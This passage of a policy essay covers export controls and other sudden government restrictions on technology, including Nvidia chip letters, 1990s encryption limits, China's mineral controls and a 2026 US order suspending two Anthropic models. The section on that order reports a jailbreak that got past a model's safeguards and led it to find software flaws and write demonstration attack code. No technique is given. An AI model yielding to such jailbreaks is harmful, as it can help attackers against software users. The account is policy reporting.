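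BIS can act faster still by sending an *"is informed" letter*, a private letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company at once. The power already appears in a 2001 copy of the Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy*, but BIS rarely used it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) was seeing "more and more" of the letters. He complained that they covered items missing from the public control list and did not treat everyone equally. A company that receives no letter can presumably keep selling items that its rival now needs a licence to export.

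Officials evidently find "is-informed" notices useful. By 2024 BIS was also sending milder notices, including "red flag" letters about suspicious customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). The government has since adopted "is-informed" notices for imports of connected-vehicle hardware (eCFR's *“Is-informed” notices*).

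Sharing knowledge can count as exporting even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees, or to research that scientists ordinarily publish. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justifies the rule by saying that no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working side by side. Export controls can therefore interrupt work inside an American laboratory, a possibility that became more important after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

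### From a letter to a halted shipment

For example, BIS sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter in August 2022 under a section of the regulations about military customers, according to Lowenstein Sandler. That section requires BIS to find an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will use the item for military purposes in one of a few named countries, including China and Russia, but not to show that anyone has done so. The notice comes from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or somebody acting at that official's direction. It can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days.

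On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to send two chips to China or Russia, according to a company statement quoted in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (Tom's Hardware, 2022). The chips were the A100, which powered many AI data centres, and its successor, the H100, which Nvidia was still developing.

Under BIS rules, an exporter who receives such a notice "may not proceed any further" without a licence, even if the goods are already in transit. A crate of A100s changing planes in Taipei would have had to stay there. Nvidia could apply for a licence, but BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) states that officials review applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

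The public learned of the order five days later, when Nvidia said in a filing on 31 August that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD, a rival, disclosed restrictions the same evening. Nvidia's shares then had their biggest intraday fall since March 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022).

The government partly relented within a week. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that on 1 September Nvidia announced that it could make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100. It could also support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. It still could not sell to Chinese customers. Officials had consulted no one before acting and, predictably, had evidently not worked out how much of Nvidia's own engineering depended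 on China.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government had long treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad. It wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from hiding their messages from American intelligence. From 1992 companies could easily export software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were no more than 40 bits long. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

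Many programmers thought the controls were hopeless. Eric Hughes, who co-founded the cypherpunks, a group that promoted privacy through encryption, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that cryptography would inevitably spread worldwide. He argued that software can't be destroyed and that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". The controls were still in force when he made this unusually clear claim that restrictions on a technology could not be enforced.

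In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

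In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court, suing for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that requiring a licence for source code violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. More than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

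In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption, whatever the key length, after a technical review. Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuit, because the judges had ruled only on source code and the government also loosened controls on finished products. Exporters must still ask BIS to classify certain encryption products before they can use the standard exemption.

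The encryption controls were not an abrupt restriction, because they were in place before the internet created a mass market for encryption and no event triggered them. When the government moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department in December 1996, the new rule took effect on the day of publication, but it mostly continued or loosened existing limits. The case is better evidence of how long controls can last, since these held back American companies for most of a decade even though people widely evaded them.

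### AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Chips are easier to control than encryption software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

| Announced | What needed a licence | Notice | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | A100 and H100 chips for China and Russia | None | $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter |
| 7 October 2022 | Advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking tools for China | None for some parts, two weeks for others | Largely the same sales |
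| 17 October 2023 | Slower chips designed to meet the 2022 limits | 30 days, cut to six for the strongest | Little at first, by its own forecast |
| 9 April 2025 | The H20 chip for China | None | $4.5 billion charge; $2.5 billion of orders unshipped |
| 16 November 2026 | Chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Three days; 90 for existing services | Not yet reported |

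In each case the official reason was national security, usually the risk that chips would help China's armed forces. The 2022 rule also restricted some work that Americans did for Chinese chip factories, so a few engineers had to choose between their jobs and their legal status as "US persons".

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with slower versions of its chips, just within the limits. The October 2023 rule restricted these too. BIS gave companies 30 days to prepare, but six days after the announcement the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its strongest chips applied immediately. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

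The H20 letter was the most expensive. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, and took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it had made or ordered but no longer expected to sell. It also expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

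The indefinite restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15% of its Chinese H20 revenue in return. China's government then discouraged its own companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, for a 25% share.

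The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, never took full effect. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licensing system never bound anyone, so it does not count as a restriction.

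### Smuggling and rented chips

Buyers in China had several ways to get chips. Some bought weaker chips legally and may have misused them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, alleged in April 2025 that Tencent had very likely broken existing rules by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large AI model. The institute was arguing for a ban on the H20 at the time, so this is an advocate's reading of the evidence.

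Others smuggled the stronger chips. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, but even 10,000 chips would fill a large data centre.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

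Renting chips abroad, however, was legal. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that nobody could legally ship to China.

The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies with parents in those countries, and it counts linked data centres together so that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two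 buildings. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because buyers there might pass them on.

A restriction that depends on what a supplier knows about its customers is harder to enforce than one on shipments. A Chinese company could rent chips through a subsidiary that hides its ownership, which is presumably why the rule makes chip exporters and data centres investigate who controls their customers.

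### China's gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has a similar legal system. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the commerce ministry require licences by issuing an announcement. China also dominates the production of several minerals that other countries' factories cannot easily replace. It produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in radar and fast chips, and most of its germanium, which is used in fibre optics and night-vision equipment.

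On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August, giving companies four weeks' notice. It cited national security and denied that the measure was aimed at any country, but the Netherlands had published new limits on sales of chipmaking machines three days earlier. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August.

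Later measures took effect faster. On 3 December 2024, one day after another round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States with immediate effect. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China immediately began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in small, powerful magnets for electric motors. Ford shut an SUV plant in Chicago for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets.

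Some buyers found other routes. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after the December ban, although neither country mines much antimony. In May 2025 China began a campaign against smuggling strategic minerals, so its officials evidently thought smugglers were evading the controls.

China issued the broadest rules on 9 October 2025. They added five more rare earths to the list and, from 1 December, would have required a licence for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. China was copying the United States, which had used its chip controls to claim authority over foreign products that contain or depend on American ones. The ministry said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users. It acted ten days after the US extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned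 by blacklisted firms.

Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff, and he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce at the end of October. On 7 November China suspended the new rules for a year. The controls on rare-earth know-how had applied since the day they were announced, but the licence requirement for the five additional metals was due to take effect the day after the suspension, and the 0.1% rule more than three weeks after it. The April licence requirements stayed in force. In mid-November 2026, ABC News still described the two countries as observing a "fragile truce on trade".

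These controls are weak evidence about technologies thought unstoppable, because nobody had claimed that a government could not restrict exports of a metal it produced. They do show how quickly a government can act when it wants to retaliate.

### Coding the controls

All five cases in the table used export licences.

| Entry | US encryption | Chip letters, 2022 | H20 letter, 2025 | Remote access, 2026 | China's rare earths, April 2025 |
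|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought unstoppable | Strong: Hughes, 1993 | Weak | Weak | Weak | No |
| Trigger | None | None named | None named | Megaspeed scandal, or earlier warnings | US tariffs, 2 April 2025 |
| First binding act | Cold War arms rules | 26 August 2022 | 9 April 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 4 April 2025 |
| Exemptions | Short keys; printed code | Other countries; Nvidia's own development work | Other countries | Smaller amounts of computing | Other rare earths |
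| End | Mostly lifted, January 2000 | Replaced by the rule of 7 October 2022 | Eased from July 2025 | In force | Left out of the November 2025 truce |

The rare earth licences are clearly abrupt, with a lag of two days. The chip letters are harder to code. The companies had no notice, but officials cited a risk rather than an event, so there is no confirmed trigger from which to measure the lag. The most likely trigger for the H20 letter is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025, which would give a lag of under three months. A count should flag the chip letters.

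### Which controls came as a surprise?

Company accounts are a better guide to whether companies expected the controls than what executives said afterwards. On 24 August 2022, two days before the first letter, Nvidia published a sales forecast that included about $400 million of the sales the letter put at risk, according to finanzen.at (2022). Nvidia is unlikely to have included those sales if it had known about the letter. The October rule was less surprising, at least to chip companies, because BIS had already sent the letters.

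Investors and executives knew before the H20 letter that a restriction was possible, but they misjudged whether it would happen. Journalists had reported in January 2025 that officials were considering one, and members of Congress had asked for it. But on 9 April, the day of the letter, NPR reported that the White House had dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge suggests that it had kept building up stock through months of warnings.

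The timing of the remote-access rule was more surprising than the policy. The House had already passed a bill on the subject, and Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", though Morrison Foerster noted that some of its provisions were not generally anticipated. BIS (2026) gave the growth of cloud computing as its reason and did not mention Megaspeed. Yet the rule came out the week after Huang briefly resigned over his ties to a former head of that company. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal.

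Officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages in a week, so they probably had much of the text ready. They had apparently delayed for political reasons. The Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

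## Restrictions on AI so far

Controls on chips limit the hardware developers can use to build models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used the same body of law to restrict two finished models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. By that night, no customer anywhere could use them.

A restriction on AI can touch any of five things:

- *access*: who may use a model that already exists;
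- *release*: whether, when and to whom a developer may offer a new model;
- *training*: the long computation that produces a model;
- *hardware*: the chips that do the computing;
- *construction*: the data centres that house the chips.

A restriction that cuts an AI company off from its customers for two weeks may not slow AI down, because the company can spend that time training its next model.

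### Three days on the market

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards to block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models |
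| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department lets some organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
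| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for releasing GPT-5.6 to the public |

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's best models. The company had introduced an earlier version of Mythos in April and later got the government's approval to share it with 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

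The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way past Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify several software flaws and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

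The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

The directive came that afternoon as an "is informed" letter, the kind of private notice that had stopped Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. It barred every foreign national from both models, in the United States or abroad, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use the models.

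### The government's reasons and the company's objections

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

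Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration attack, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

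The company also argued that the government's standard was impossible to meet. Probably no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over each one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic objected to the procedure as well. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

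The government may have been right to worry about Mythos but relied on weak evidence against Fable. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the original and revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts did not think the jailbreak showed that Fable was poorly protected.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency BIS, denied that Amazon had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. The timing makes this hard to accept as a full explanation. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said the officials did not object. They changed their minds within a day of hearing from Jassy.

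Some people suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But an administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

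### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. The rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner as an export fits a model's weights fairly well. But Fable's users received only answers from Anthropic's servers, never the weights, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's likely defence. The government could argue that access gradually hands over the technology through *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The essay identifies a precedent against this argument in the export rules. They treat showing a foreigner a program's human-readable source code as an export, but not showing the machine-readable version, even though a patient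 engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, though its restrictions applied to all foreigners. Its other legal basis was a power in the 2018 export control statute to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained what somebody needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but not banning all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, presumably because its members thought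 the law did not already cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later the department withdrew the order.

### The terms of Fable's return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

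In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, which inconveniences programmers.

Under Lutnick's letter, the department can reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes this passage and points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, many of whom had built products on the model, had no say in these decisions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,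 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

### OpenAI's limited preview

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. About 20 companies got access on 26 June.

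Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview "at their request" for partners whose names the company had shared with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. When the preview ended after more testing, a White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI permission, saying in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted."

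The official was relying on Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The Director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

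*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is narrower than the ban on compulsory licences that people on both sides have described. Nothing "in this section" of the order authorises a licensing requirement for developing or releasing models, but a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department's export powers come from another law, so the department did not clearly violate the president's order when it imposed a licence ten days later, though the licence made the word "voluntary" less convincing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

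OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline, so it might have accepted some delay anyway. But a company would need unusual confidence to refuse such a request two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best product off the market.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The June order was not the first government order to cut off a popular AI product. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

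Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models, did not tell people it was collecting their data, and did not check whether users were children. In April it listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to it, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline. The Garante also blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of it the next month.

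| Entry | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches | Access | Release | Access |
| Thought unstoppable | Mixed: the "genie" remarks of 2023 were about AI in general | Mixed, for the same reason | Weak |
| Trigger | Amazon's report reaches officials, 11 June 2026 | The model's hacking abilities | Data leak, 20 March 2023 |
| First binding act | Directive, 12 June 2026 | None | Order, 30 March 2023 |
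| Legal route | Export licence | Request | Data protection order |
| Exemptions | US citizens and permanent residents, on paper | About 20 companies | Users outside Italy |
| End | 30 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 28 April 2023 |

The American directive and the Italian order were both abrupt, coming one day and ten days after their triggers. The American directive would still be abrupt if its trigger was instead the first Mythos model in April. The GPT-5.6 preview does not count as a restriction, because no government act required OpenAI to do anything.

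An Nvidia scientist told senators in 2023 that the genie was out of the bottle, but he was talking about algorithms that anyone can copy and send. Neither order disproves that claim. One letter to one company was enough to stop Fable because it ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A government could not have recalled a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

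### Promises, unused powers and bills

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An auditor's bad report might delay a release, but only if the company chose to act on it.

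Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though it has not yet done so. Such a request is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally has a right to be heard first, so the Commission would probably take weeks to act, whereas the Commerce Department acted in an afternoon.

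US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far broader restriction on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls for a pause from people in industry and government. Congress has not passed the bill.

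The pause has no fixed end date, like the 2014 halt on gain-of-function funding, which lasted more than three years instead of one. A prosecutor might also argue that some models already on sale meet the definition of superintelligence.

In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a much milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would create an AI authority and make companies that train models give the authority a record of the data they used, but it would not stop them from training anything. Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support, and this one has not become law.

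### Moratoria on data centres

Local and national governments have been more willing to halt data centre construction than AI models. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality paused new data centres for a year in July 2019. Singapore stopped approving them the same year and resumed selectively in 2022. In February 2022 the Dutch government halted new permits for the largest sites for nine months, about two months after a town council approved a huge and unpopular data centre for Meta. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents protested against a proposed site near the city's drinking-water wells.

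These moratoria were binding, and some came quickly. But officials were worried about electricity, land and water, and the moratoria of 2019 and 2022 came before ChatGPT. They also covered small areas, so a developer could build somewhere else. A national moratorium in the United States would affect AI more, because so much of the world's AI computing is there. Sanders called for one in December 2025, but Congress has not enacted it.

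### Has any government halted training?

| What it touches | Binding so far | Voluntary, unused or not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Italy's blocks on ChatGPT, 2023, and DeepSeek, 2025; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, 2026 | – |
| Release | – | GPT-5.6 preview; Executive Order 14409; White House accord; EU power to restrict or recall models |
| Training | Limits on the use of personal data only | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which also covers release; British bill, which would require records |
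| Hardware | US chip controls since 2022 | – |
| Construction | Data centre moratoria in Singapore, the Netherlands and some US localities | National moratorium in the United States |

No government is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop training a frontier model. The closest case was in July 2024, when Brazil's data protection authority told Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train its AI or pay 50,000 reais a day. Meta could still train on other data. The order came within a week of the new privacy policy that prompted it, and the authority lifted it at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users how it used their data and make it easier for them to object.

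The June order cut off foreign researchers at Anthropic from both models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. If the department had kept the order in force and extended it to models still in development, a company with many foreign engineers would have struggled to continue its work. Instead, Anthropic kept its staff working on new safeguards.

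A secret order is possible because "is informed" letters are private, but it would be hard to hide for long. Nvidia disclosed its 2022 letter within five days because investors needed to know about the lost sales, and Anthropic published a statement the night its letter arrived. Halting a large training run would idle many expensive chips and frustrate hundreds of employees, some of whom would probably talk to a reporter.

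Chip controls affect training most, since a Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough advanced chips has to train smaller models or wait. But a developer is still free to train any model it has enough computing power for.

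## A wider sample, including technologies that were not restricted

Governments acted in nearly all the cases described so far, because those are the cases people write about. The list shows that abrupt restrictions are possible and how they work, but not how often they happen, because it includes few technologies that nobody restricted.

Suppose that a historian in each of two invented worlds compiles a list of famous bans:

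| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies called unstoppable | 10 | 100 |
| Abruptly restricted | 8 | 8 |
| Never abruptly restricted | 2 | 92 |
| Cases on the historian's list | 8 | 8 |
| True share restricted | 80% | 8% |

The two lists are equally long, but a government in World A is ten times as likely to restrict the next technology.

Political scientists call this mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested a theory built this way. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all kept trade unions weak, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they repressed labour. Across the full sample, repression explained about 7%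 of the variation in growth, and countries that repressed labour more grew, if anything, slightly more slowly.

Among East Asian countries alone, however, repression explained 56% of the variation. Those countries grew unusually fast on average, so choosing cases by region had much the same effect as choosing them by growth. A sample of technologies can be biased in the same way if whatever brings a technology into the sample also makes a ban more likely.

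### A rule for choosing cases

This sample consists of technologies that, since 1970, people have widely called unstoppable and that have drawn a prominent call for a ban or halt, whether or not a government then acted. Observation starts in the year of the call.

Including only technologies that faced calls for a ban excludes ones like the microwave oven, which few people seriously wanted to prohibit. But such calls also make a restriction more likely, so the resulting rate applies only to technologies that already face them, as AI does. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that disputes about such bias sometimes stall over the right frame of comparison. A rate for all new technologies would require a much larger sample and would surely be lower.

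Few technologies pass a strict test of having been "widely called unstoppable". The sample includes recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and CFCs, though the evidence that they pass is weak. It excludes AI chips and rare earths because nobody had prominently claimed that governments could not restrict their export.

An order against a single company counts here if officials were worried about what the technology does, but not if they were worried about who owns the company. This rule includes the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and excludes India's June 2020 ban on the Chinese video app TikTok, which came two weeks after a deadly border clash with China.

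### Nuclear power

Germany's first binding act after the Fukushima accident came months before its phase-out law. The earthquake struck Japan on Friday 11 March 2011, and the following Tuesday Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors would shut for three months, according to DW's *Off the grid* (2011). The last of them went offline that Saturday. Together the seven had produced about a third of the country's nuclear power. A court later found the order against one plant, Biblis, unlawful, but by then it had closed for good.

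The Fukushima accident had not made German reactors more dangerous. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the government's safety experts reported in May that German plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and power cuts. An ethics commission concluded that the risks might be the same but that people now saw them differently. It recommended a phase-out within a decade, and parliament passed the law on 30 June by a large majority.

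The law was also less of a break with earlier policy than it looks. *After Fukushima*, by Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), explains that a 2002 law had already banned new plants and limited existing ones to an average life of 32 years. Merkel's government extended those lives in December 2010 and cancelled the extension the following August. But the sudden shutdowns of March 2011 were new, so Germany still counts as a clear case of abrupt restriction.

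Italy's 1987 referendum came too late after Chernobyl to count as abrupt. Italians voted again in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and blocked a government plan to return to nuclear power. The second vote was fast enough to count as abrupt, but it stopped only planned reactors because Italy no longer had any running. In the United States, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for several months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the American entry is arguable.

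Germany's environment minister called the 2011 decision "irreversible". No German reactor has restarted, but several other governments have recently turned back towards nuclear power:

- Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. The government has since stopped the dismantling of all the country's reactors and wants to take them over from their operator, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*.
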